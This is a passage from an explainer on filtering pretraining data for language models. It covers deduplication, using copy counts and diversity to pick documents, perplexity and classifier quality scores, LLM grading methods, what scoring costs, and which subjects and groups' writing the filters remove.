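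They then deduplicated each crawl separately, so the same page could still appear once in each crawl. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb. They also tried four lighter kinds of global deduplication on top of this, and all of them lowered the scores. One kept a single page per web address, which removed 71.5% of the tokens. Another kept a single copy of each line, which removed 77.8%.

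Removing duplicates can lower a dataset's average quality. Suppose 100 good pages stay online for years and appear in 50 crawls each, while 5,000 spam pages appear in only one crawl each. Good pages then make up half of the 10,000 documents. Global deduplication keeps one copy of each page, which cuts the good share to 2%. Deduplicating each crawl separately keeps the share at half.

Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters with fewer than about 100 copies can harm performance.

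Their experiments may understate the harm from duplicates left in the data. They considered an extreme case of 100 identical crawls with 200 billion tokens each. A random sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each document 1.75 times on average, while training on all 20 trillion would repeat each document 100 times. A dataset deduplicated only within each crawl could therefore do well in a short training run and still waste compute in a much longer one.

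Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also found little benefit from removing whole documents. They started with a 6.28-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu, much larger than the original release, and trained models with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token, on 295 billion tokens:

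| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28T | 51.9 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01T | 51.5 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated passage | 0.80T | 52.1 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays | 0.94T | 52.8 |
| MinHash, then a variable number of copies | 0.91T | 52.9 |

MinHash removed 84% of the text with almost no effect on the average. The method in the last row keeps most copies of a short passage that occurs a few times, but only one copy of a very common or long passage. It keeps at most about a dozen copies of any passage. Wang and colleagues chose this rule after reading samples, in which the most frequent passages were mostly menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while the rarer repeats included ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

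The differences in the table are small, but the same approach helped more on web pages with code. It removed 11% of the tokens in those pages and raised the average score on five benchmarks from 38.0 to 41.4.

### The number of copies as a sign of quality

If good pages tend to have more copies, developers can use the number of copies to choose documents. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested this on DCLM-Baseline, which still contains many near copies. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, choosing the text in different ways:

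| Training text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Random sample after global deduplication | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| One copy of each document with at least 7 copies | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Random groups of duplicates, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy of the best documents by copy count and classifier score | 46.1 | 46.0 |

The random sample takes less than 4% of the dataset, so it rarely includes two copies of the same document. But a document with five copies is about five times as likely to be included as a unique one. Global deduplication removes this advantage, and scores fall. Training on all the copies gives much lower scores, with MMLU at the level of random guessing. So the number of copies is useful for choosing documents, but training should leave out most of the copies.

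How much global deduplication hurts performance depends on the tool. With another team's deduplicated version of the same dataset, the CORE score was 43.6. At 12.6 billion parameters, a model trained on that version scored 53.3, compared with 55.0 for one trained on the random sample.

Some recent pipelines remove duplicates globally but record how many copies each document had. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) uses this count as one of many quality signals. *K2-V2* (2025) repeats documents that had more copies more often, from 3 times for those with 2 to 5 copies to 10 times for those with more than 1,000. These weights were based on a rule of thumb and small experiments. The top weight hardly matters because documents with more than 1,000 copies make up less than 0.01% of the training mix.

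*FineWeb2* measured the share of documents its cleaning rules rejected at each number of copies. In most languages it examined, the rules rejected a larger share of unique documents and of the most heavily copied ones than of those in between, which is a reason not to favor the most copied pages.

They therefore repeated documents up to 10 times where the rejection rate was lowest, and kept a single copy where it was above average. In tests with 1.46-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, this generally improved scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little or not at all. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a European Portuguese dataset that similarly gives more weight to documents with more copies, but limits the weight of very large clusters because they are probably spam or boilerplate.

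### Selecting for diversity

Some methods remove duplicates and also try to make the remaining text as varied as possible. D4 (2023) applies SemDeDup, clusters the remaining embeddings again, and discards the documents closest to the cluster centers because they are the most typical. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that adding D4 after SemDeDup gave no further gain on a test of recognizing manufacturing terms. This is weak evidence about general language models because it comes from a short training run of a small specialist model.

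Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, choose documents that differ most from those already selected. They find the main directions in which the selected embeddings vary and give a new document $z$ the leverage score

$$\ell(z) = \sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the document embedding's component along direction $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ is the share of the selected text along that direction, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If 90% of the selected text lies along one direction and 10% along another, a new document along the common direction scores about 1.1, and one along the rare direction scores 10. The program adds the highest-scoring documents, updates the shares and repeats.

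Ma and colleagues tested this on a Common Crawl snapshot after rule-based cleaning and deduplication, training 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens. When they kept half the documents, models trained on those selected by leverage scores averaged 48.2% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with 47.7% for a random half. When they kept 40%, the averages were 48.9% with leverage scores and 47.7% with random selection. The 1.31-point gain the paper emphasizes is over DSIR, a method that selects text resembling Wikipedia and books and did worse than random selection in this test.

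Favoring unusual documents is consistent with the finding that pages without duplicates are often poor, because leverage scores and copy counts measure different things. An article on a rare subject can have many copies, and a spam page that exists only once can resemble millions of others. A developer could therefore use both measures.

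## How do models score the quality of documents?

A quality score depends on a document's own text, whereas copy counts and leverage scores compare the document with the rest of a dataset. Scoring methods differ mainly in the source of their quality standard, which may be a collection such as Wikipedia or the judgment of a large language model.

### Perplexity under a reference model

One early method scores a document by its perplexity under a small language model trained on text that the developer considers good. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) trained such models on Wikipedia in 48 languages. Each is a 5-gram model, which uses counts of short sequences in its training text to estimate the probability of a token from the four before it. If the model gives the tokens of a page a typical probability of 1 in 200, the page's perplexity is 200. Pages that resemble Wikipedia more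 closely have lower perplexity.

The CCNet pipeline sorts the pages in each language by perplexity and divides them into equal thirds. Its developers trained word embeddings on each third and tested them on analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?" For English, accuracy was 77.9% with the lowest-perplexity third, whose pages are most like Wikipedia, 74.2% with the middle third and 62.0% with the highest-perplexity third. The order was the same for Polish, but the gaps were smaller.

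Wenzek and colleagues still deleted nothing based on this score, because the last third contained some valid text along with lists of keywords. The valid text, such as chatty blog comments and posts on specialist forums, used a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's. By contrast, CC-100, a multilingual dataset built with the same pipeline, contains only text with low perplexity.

Keeping the text with the lowest perplexity is not always best. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) used reference models of up to 52 billion parameters to score 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed rule-based filters. They then trained 124-million-parameter models for 33 billion tokens on the text with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, keeping 10% to 70% of the dataset.

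Training on the middle range worked best. With the largest reference model, training on the middle half lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. These gains are small, but the model trained on the middle 30% went through its text more than 14 times, compared with about four times for the model trained on everything. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, the gain from pruning was 1.5%.

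More elaborate scores did worse than simpler ones. EL2N measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct tokens early in training. The memorization score is the share of tokens 33 to 64 of a passage that the reference model reproduces exactly when given the first 32. Neither score beat training on the full dataset, and both needed more compute than the simpler scores.

The two teams probably reached different conclusions because they used different reference models. Low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia means that a page resembles an encyclopedia, while under a large model trained on general web text it means only that the page is predictable. Predictable pages can be full of stock phrases and templates, from which a new model learns little. The tests also differed. Marion and colleagues measured perplexity on text from the same crawl, so discarding any common type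 of page was likely to worsen their results.

An experiment in the DCLM testbed fits this explanation. Li and colleagues measured perplexity with a 154-million-parameter reference model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Keeping the text with the lowest perplexity raised the CORE score of 1.4-billion-parameter models from 27.5 to 29.0. It therefore seems right to keep low-perplexity text when the reference model's training text is carefully selected, and text with middling perplexity when it is ordinary web text.

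### Classifiers trained on a reference set

A binary classifier learns to distinguish good text from ordinary web text using examples of both, whereas a perplexity score uses only examples of good text. OpenAI used such a classifier to filter the Common Crawl part of GPT-3's training data. The good examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points.

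Many later classifiers use fastText, the library that pipelines also use for language identification. In a fastText classifier with two labels, each word in effect has one weight, positive if the word is more typical of the reference set and negative if it is more typical of the web. For a document with $n$ words, the score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar{w}}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i,$$

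where $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$. An average weight of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and an average of −2 gives 0.12. Word order has no effect unless the developer also gives weights to pairs of neighboring words. Adding pairs raised the CORE score from 40.0 to 41.0 in a DCLM test with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

Li and colleagues trained their classifier on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web documents. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers, many of them written by language models. The rest came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They paired each question with its highest-rated answer and left out questions with fewer than three comments or no well-rated answer. They then scored every document in the pool with the classifier and kept the top 10%.

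The choice of good examples matters a lot. The table compares reference sets for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Each classifier kept the top 10% of documents.

| Reference set | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

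OpenWebText2 is a public imitation of WebText, and the third row approximates the reference set for GPT-3. These conventional choices gave lower CORE scores than using no classifier. A developer who tested only Wikipedia could have concluded that classifiers do not work.

The size of the gain also depends on the training settings. These runs used a low learning rate (how much each update changes the model's parameters). With a higher rate, the OpenHermes and ELI5 classifier raised CORE from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5 to 38.3.

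A classifier can also learn accidental differences between its two sets of examples. The heading "See Also" or "References" appears in 90% of Wikipedia articles, so a classifier could score well in training by checking for these words. The DCLM team deleted both headings from the Wikipedia examples. For the random web documents, they used text extracted with trafilatura, which removes more menus and notices than resiliparse. They suspect the cleaner text helped, because menus and notices would otherwise make web text easy to identify.

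### Grades from a large language model

A developer can describe good text in a prompt instead of collecting examples of it, and have a large language model grade documents. Grading billions of pages this way takes a lot of compute, so most teams grade a sample and train a much smaller model to predict the grades, a method called distillation.

FineWeb-Edu is the best-known dataset made this way. Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt lists criteria, and the model adds points as a page meets them, which worked better than asking for a single overall rating. They also told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because it might otherwise favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

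The small scorer has two parts. An existing embedding model computes an embedding $e$ for each page, and a linear regression predicts the grade as

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot e + b.$$

The team trained only the regression, on 410,000 of the graded pages, and left the embedding model unchanged. They rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3, so a raw prediction of about 2.5 was enough. They chose this threshold because stricter and looser ones gave a worse balance between knowledge tests, such as MMLU, and other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag.

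On the remaining 50,000 graded pages, the scorer had an F1 score of 82% for identifying pages that Llama rated at least 3. F1 combines the share of the scorer's selected pages that had such a rating with the share of all pages with such a rating that the scorer selected. The scorer therefore makes a fair number of mistakes even when judged by Llama's ratings.

The FineWeb-Edu filter raised MMLU scores from 33% to 37% and ARC scores from 46% to 57%. It also shortened training. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while models trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on this test, needed about 300 billion.

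Ask-LLM is a simpler method that skips distillation. It prompts a language model to judge whether a document would be useful for training, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the answer "yes". This produces a finely graded score without generating text. The original version used Google's Flan-T5 models. Li and colleagues built their own version with Mistral-7B-Instruct after trying several models and prompts. They prompt the model to judge whether the text is well structured, informative, useful for open-ended tasks such as writing letters, and free of harmful content. They give it only the first 1,024 tokens of each document.

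QuRating, a method from 2024, relies on comparisons because a language model may judge which of two texts is better more consistently than it can grade one text alone. A large model compares pairs of texts on qualities such as writing style and educational value. A smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, then learns to give each text a score $s$ that fits these judgments:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

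The small model is trained to score text A 1 point higher than text B if the large model picks A 73% of the time, and 2 points higher if it picks A 88% of the time. After training, the small model can score any document without comparing it with another.

### How the methods compare

The DCLM testbed provides the clearest comparison. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens, using a different method to select the text each time. Each method selected from web text that had already gone through the RefinedWeb rules and duplicate removal.

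| Selection method | CORE |
|---|---|
| None (rules and duplicate removal only) | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| Ask-LLM | 28.6 |
| Lowest perplexity | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits | 29.2 |
| fastText with OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 30.2 |

PageRank measures how central a website is in the network of links between sites, without using the page's text. Top-k average logits is similar to perplexity, but measures a model's confidence that the correct word is among a small number of reasonable choices.

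The results in the table are too noisy at this scale to rank Ask-LLM and the two perplexity-like methods. The fastText classifier's 2.7-point lead over no selection is more convincing. Its one-point lead over the next method may partly reflect extra tuning, because the team tried many more reference sets and settings for fastText than for most of the alternatives.

The linear classifier on embeddings did not help, although FineWeb-Edu's scorer has almost the same design. The difference in results may come from the embedding model or the training examples.

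The team divided the pool into fifths by PageRank and trained a model on each. All five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, below the 27.8 of a model trained on a random sample of the whole pool. The difference could be noise, or a mixture of central and obscure sites may be better than either alone.

A filter's agreement with human judgment was a poor guide to how well models trained on its selection would perform. The DCLM team asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge whether each of about 500 documents would be good training text. Given one document that the majority called good and one that it called bad, Ask-LLM scored the good one higher about 82% of the time. The best and the worst fastText filters both did so about 73% of the time. Yet models trained on Ask-LLM's selection had a CORE score of about 28.5, while models trained on the selections of several fastText filters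 scored above 31.

Comparing FineWeb-Edu with DCLM-Baseline is harder because the two datasets also differ in text extraction, filtering rules and duplicate removal. Models with 412 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens, had CORE scores of 18.3 with FineWeb-Edu and 18.0 with DCLM-Baseline. For models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 276 billion tokens, the scores were 41.9 and 48.7. At that larger size, DCLM-Baseline also led by almost 10 points on MMLU when the model's answer was the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest probability, but the two were about equal when it was the full answer text with the highest probability.

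### Combining several scores

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline each discard about 90% of the text that reaches their quality filter. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (*GneissWeb*, 2025) aimed to keep about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so that the dataset would be large enough for the long first stage of pretraining. They first removed repeated passages, then combined four measures of document quality.

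Two of the measures are fastText classifiers, and a page needs to pass only one of them. The first is DCLM's classifier. The team trained the second mainly on synthetic textbooks, stories and articles, along with 10,000 web pages that a large model had rated highly for educational value.

The third measure is a readability formula called McAlpine EFLAW. It adds the number of words to the number of short words (up to three letters), then divides by the number of sentences. A sentence of 25 words, eight of them short, scores 33. A list of 400 keywords with no periods counts as one sentence and scores at least 400, so the formula can detect text that isn't prose.

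The fourth is the number of tokens per character. English prose typically has about one token for every four characters, while strings of serial numbers or garbled symbols need more tokens for the same length. A document far outside the usual range in either direction is often defective.

Scientific and medical pages have long sentences and unusual words, so applying the same limits on readability and tokens per character to every page would remove too many of them. The team trained four more classifiers to recognize pages about science, education, technology and health, and gave these pages looser limits. Extending the looser limits to news and finance made results worse.

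The final rule keeps a document if

$$(\text{DCLM or second classifier}) \text{ and } (\text{readability or tokens per character}).$$

Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of GneissWeb scored an average of 67.3 across 11 benchmarks, 2.73 points more than models trained on FineWeb. On a set of 20 benchmarks, the gain was 1.75 points. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, the gain on the 11 benchmarks was 2.14 points. Each figure is an average over three random samples of the data, and the standard deviations were below 0.3.

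Part of this gain comes from removing repeated passages rather than from quality scoring. That step alone raised the average score by 1.4 points in a separate test with 1.4-billion-parameter models, also trained on 350 billion tokens. The exact rule for combining the measures seems to matter less. Emami Gohari and colleagues tested five such rules with 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 35 billion tokens, and the averages ranged from 51.1 to 51.7, compared with 50.7 for FineWeb. In another test of that size, the readability filter alone raised the average by 1.3 points, though on fewer benchmarks.

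In a comparison of 1.4-billion-parameter models, each trained on 350 billion tokens, the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 61.4, and those trained on GneissWeb and FineWeb-Edu both scored 58.4. GneissWeb has more than twice as many tokens as DCLM-Baseline and more than seven times as many as FineWeb-Edu, but these training runs were too short to show the benefit of its larger size.

### Grading groups of similar documents

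Similar documents often deserve similar grades, so a large model could grade a few documents from each group of similar ones and apply the result to the rest of the group. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to avoid training a small scorer.

They first compute embeddings for all documents and arrange them in a tree. Each document starts as its own cluster. In every round, each cluster joins the one most similar to it, and after five rounds there are six levels, from single documents up to the whole dataset. The algorithm then works down from the top:

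1. Draw 100 random documents from a cluster and have a large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade each from 0 to 5.
2. Divide the average grade by 5 to get a number between 0 and 1.
3. If the result is above an upper threshold, keep the whole cluster. If it is below a lower threshold, discard the whole cluster.
4. Otherwise, split the cluster into its branches and repeat the process for each.

Suppose a cluster of a million gardening pages has an average grade of 0.35. Because this falls between the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, the algorithm splits the cluster. If one branch contains growing guides and averages 0.7, the algorithm keeps all of it, and if another contains seed-shop listings and averages 0.1, it discards all of that. The algorithm has then used about 300 grades to decide which of the million pages to keep.

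The method comes with a proof that it needs few grades when the tree contains large branches of mostly good or mostly bad documents. If the algorithm ends with $K$ clusters and draws $m$ documents from each cluster it examines, it needs at most $2Km$ grades. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average quality of the kept text falls short of the upper threshold by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1.3K/\delta)}{m}}.$$

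With $m=100$, $K=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 0.32. That is wider than the gap between the thresholds used with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, 0.1 and 0.2, so the guarantee is not very informative about the actual experiments. In practice, the team used a less cautious estimate of the error.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens from FineWeb, The Pile or C4. Filtering improved average accuracy on eight benchmarks by a relative 1–5%. The largest gains were on ARC and OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. A general prompt about quality did about as well as the FineWeb-Edu prompt.

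The share of text kept ranged from about 4% of FineWeb to half of The Pile. The team counted 173 billion tokens in C4, so a filter that left 172 billion would have removed almost none of them.

The new method did better than FineWeb-Edu's scorer for the two smaller models and about equally well for the largest. The team calls this comparison inconclusive because a different language model supplied the grades. FineWeb-Edu's scorer did not raise MMLU scores on average in these tests, although it did in the original experiments, which used other models and longer training.

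### What scoring costs

Among the methods that run on GPUs, some need more than 200 times as much compute to score a document as others, and the simplest methods need no GPU. The table gives rough estimates for a million documents of about 700 tokens each, the average length in the version of FineWeb that Busa-Fekete and colleagues used.

| Method | Computing time per million documents |
|---|---|
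| fastText classifier | 0.3 CPU-core hours |
| 5-gram perplexity | 3 CPU-core hours |
| FineWeb-Edu's scorer | 0.3 GPU hours |
| QuRating's 1.3-billion-parameter scorer | 1.3 GPU hours |
| Ask-LLM with 7 billion parameters | 7 GPU hours |
| Grading by a 70-billion-parameter model | 70 GPU hours |

The first two figures are based on speeds that Wenzek and colleagues measured in 2019, although their fastText model identified languages rather than judged quality. The third is based on the 6,000 H100 GPU-hours that Penedo and colleagues needed to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The last three assume two operations per parameter for each token and an H100 running at about 40% of its top speed. They leave out the prompt and any written explanation of the grade.

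GneissWeb uses six fastText classifiers and some simple text statistics, so it should still take only a few CPU-core hours per million documents. The compute for the tree method is harder to estimate because it needs an embedding for every document, and the large model graded just under 10% of the text in the experiments. At that rate, FineWeb could need up to 600 million grades, over a thousand times the 460,000 used for FineWeb-Edu. By the estimate in the table, those 460,000 grades took only about 30 GPU hours, so nearly all the compute for FineWeb-Edu went to running the small scorer on every page.

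Strict filters make expensive scorers harder to justify, because the developer must also score all the text that the filter discards. If a filter keeps a share $s$ of the tokens, each token kept requires scoring $1/s$ tokens. For a scorer with $N_s$ parameters and a trained model with $N$, the ratio of scoring compute to training compute for a single pass over the kept text is

$$\frac{2N_s/s}{6N} = \frac{N_s}{3sN}.$$

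If a filter keeps 10% of the text, scoring all of it with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.3 times as much compute as training a model of the same size on the text that remains. With the 154-million-parameter model that DCLM used for perplexity, scoring takes 0.07 times as much compute as training. A developer can reduce the scoring compute per model by using the same scores for many models, but Li and colleagues decided that Ask-LLM required too much compute to test at a larger scale, given its results.

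## What do quality classifiers select and leave out?

A page can get a high quality score because it resembles the classifier's reference set, because it differs from most of the web, or both. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Thiziri Nait Saada and colleagues use this distinction to explain the mismatch mentioned earlier between benchmark scores and loss on the reference set.

### How a classifier ranks documents

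Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each set. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability of drawing document $x$ from the reference set, and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier would give $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}.$$

The classifier's score rises with the ratio $p_{\text{ref}}(x)/p_{\text{web}}(x)$, so text that is common in the reference set gets only a moderate score if it is also common on the web.

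In this invented example, every page is one of four kinds:

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science explanations | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.95 |
| How-to advice | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Personal posts | 35% | 39% | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Product listings | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 0.11 |

Ranking by $p_{\text{ref}}$ alone would put how-to advice first, personal posts second and science explanations third. The classifier ranks science explanations first because they are so rare on the web, even though they make up only a fifth of the reference set.

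As the filter gets stricter, the kept text first becomes more like the reference set and then less like it. The last column of the table below gives the share of the kept text that would have to be replaced with other kinds of text to match the reference set's mix.

| Share of web kept | Kinds of page left | Mismatch with reference set |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All four | 39% |
| 60% | All except product listings | 30% |
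| 21% | Science explanations and how-to advice | 55% |
| 1% | Science explanations | 80% |

### Better benchmark scores, worse fit to the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained classifiers to filter RedPajama-V2, which contains 32 trillion tokens of web text, and then trained 350-million-parameter models on 8 billion tokens of the highest-scoring documents. They always kept enough text to avoid repetition. Their reference sets included OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers), KnowledgePile (a million documents rich in specialist knowledge), OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages), the OpenHermes and ELI5 mixture from DCLM, and ARC-Easy (the easier part of the ARC science test).

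Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. With OpenWebMath, however, accuracy dropped when the filter became too strict, probably because the remaining text was too specialized. For every reference set except ARC-Easy, loss on that set fell under mild filtering and rose under strict filtering. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, strict filtering could lead to a higher loss than no filtering.

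If a model learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set would be

$$L = H(p_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\text{kept}}).$$

The filter doesn't change the first term, the entropy of the reference set. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the kept text is from the reference set. Real models learn imperfectly, but the rising loss suggests that strict filters select text less like the reference set.

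To see where the loss rose, the team sorted KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring group but sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring one. In effect, the classifier filters the reference set too, because it gives low scores to reference documents that resemble ordinary web pages. The web pages most like those documents also score low, so the filter removes them.

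This hidden filtering seems to help on benchmarks. The high-scoring groups were closer to ARC-Easy in embedding space. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not. Importance resampling, which is designed to match the whole reference set, gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier but lower benchmark accuracy.

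The paper also reports that filtered web text can be better training data than the reference set. The team used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of RedPajama-V2, then used this selection as the reference set for a second classifier. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set. But that reference set was also filtered web text, so the experiment mostly compares a strict filter with a loose one. It does not show that filtered web pages are better than a large collection of carefully written text.

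Length was one accidental difference that affected the scores. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so a classifier trained on them gave shorter pages higher scores. Choosing different OpenOrca documents did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the team also chose ordinary web documents of similar length.

### Do the scores measure quality?

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test of whether one dataset is better than another. A cleaner dataset should produce a model that predicts even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text does:

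$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{dirty}}) \le L(\theta_{\text{dirty}}, D_{\text{dirty}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model trained on each dataset. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model trained on the dirtier text would always perform better on that text. In a real training run, the model trained on cleaner text can perform better on it because it learns more in the same number of steps.

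The team created text of known quality by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Models trained on datasets with fewer shuffled documents generally also did better on datasets with more of them. The main exceptions were models trained only on intact documents, presumably because a model that has never seen shuffled text predicts it badly. The pattern changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so small models could be enough for this test.

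Datasets ranked by a classifier trained with OpenOrca showed no such order. When the team split web text into score ranges, models trained on some of the middle ranges predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% did. The classifier's scores fail this test of quality, but the test is narrow, because a physics explanation could teach a model a lot without helping it predict shopping pages.

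The first version of the paper, from October 2025, emphasized that classifier scores may not measure quality. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, keeps this argument but focuses more on why the filters work. It concludes that they help mainly by removing bad text at scale, and that small reference sets are usually more useful for training filters than for pretraining because the sets lack diversity.

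Human judgment does not provide a clear standard either. In the DCLM experiment described earlier, filters that agreed more with people did not produce better models. Three annotators judged each document and their agreement averaged only 71%, so noisy labels could have hidden a relationship. But Li and colleagues still found little connection when they repeated the analysis with the 281 documents on which all three agreed. Closer agreement with people was associated with slightly higher scores on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, and lower scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The annotators also judged documents one at a time, so they could not tell whether the selection as a whole covered enough subjects.

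### When a filter becomes too strict

In an earlier experiment, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) found that strict filtering can lower benchmark scores even when there is no shortage of text. He trained a classifier to separate OpenWebText2 from unfiltered Common Crawl. Like GPT-3's filter, his used a random threshold for each document, so it kept some low-scoring pages. Gao used six levels of strictness, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents, and collected 40 gigabytes of text at each level. He trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set for about 13 billion tokens, if the context length was 2,048, as in GPT-3.

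Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, a looser filter did better than the strictest one. GPT-3's filter was stricter than any of these, discarding about 98.7% of its data.

Gao explains the decline with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimize for it. Resemblance to OpenWebText2 is a fair guide to quality when the filter removes only the worst pages. As the filter gets stricter, it increasingly discards reasonably good pages in favor of others that superficially resemble OpenWebText2.

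To check this, Gao trained another classifier to recognize text that resembles books. The share of such text stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, and then fell sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts declined earlier. Scores on LAMBADA, a test based on passages from novels, and PubmedQA, a medical test, fell at somewhat stricter settings. These results support the explanation but do not prove it, because the filter also changed many other features of the text.

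How strict a filter should be depends on its reference set. In DCLM's tests with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 138 billion tokens, the classifier that used OpenHermes and ELI5 as its reference set did better as the filter got stricter. The CORE score rose from 38.7 when the filter kept the top 20% of documents to 39.8 at 15% and 41.0 at 10%. Gao's reference set, OpenWebText2, did poorly in the same tests. The choice of benchmarks probably matters too. Gao averaged over many kinds of tasks, while Nait Saada and colleagues relied mainly on ARC-Easy, where training on text that explains science helps.

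### Which subjects and styles disappear

FineWeb-Edu, made by filtering FineWeb for educational value, has a different mix of subjects from the original dataset. Penedo and colleagues grouped 50,000 documents from each dataset by topic and compared the sizes of the groups. FineWeb-Edu contained a larger share of text on education, history, culture and politics, and a smaller share on business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and real estate.

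Quality filtering also changes the style of writing in the data. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu are worse at predicting not only broad web text but also tweets in African American English and posts from Gab, a social network. A developer may not mind poor predictions of abusive posts, but the same filter also worsens predictions of an ordinary dialect. Many users write informally at times, and knowledge tests such as MMLU barely measure how well a model handles informal writing.

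Word associations also differ between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. In FineWeb, words for religions often occur in phrases about dating, such as "christian dating". FineWeb-Edu has fewer such phrases and more associations typical of history and health texts, such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy".

Some classifiers strongly favor benchmark questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes a test in which the team mixed benchmark questions into web text and scored everything with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier ranked the questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times as likely to appear in training. The team's own classifier had no such strong effect, so the effect depends on how developers choose a classifier's training examples.

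### Whose pages do filters remove?

The choice of reference set also affects whose writing a model learns from. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AboutMe*, using 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creators. They extracted the creators' occupations, interests and locations from these pages, then applied ten filters to another page from each site. Four of the filters were classifiers with different reference sets.

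This table shows, for each classifier, the share of each group's pages that would be among the highest-scoring 10% and the lowest-scoring 10%. If scores were unrelated to occupation, every figure would be about 10%.

| Reference set | Most often in the top 10% | Most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
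| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
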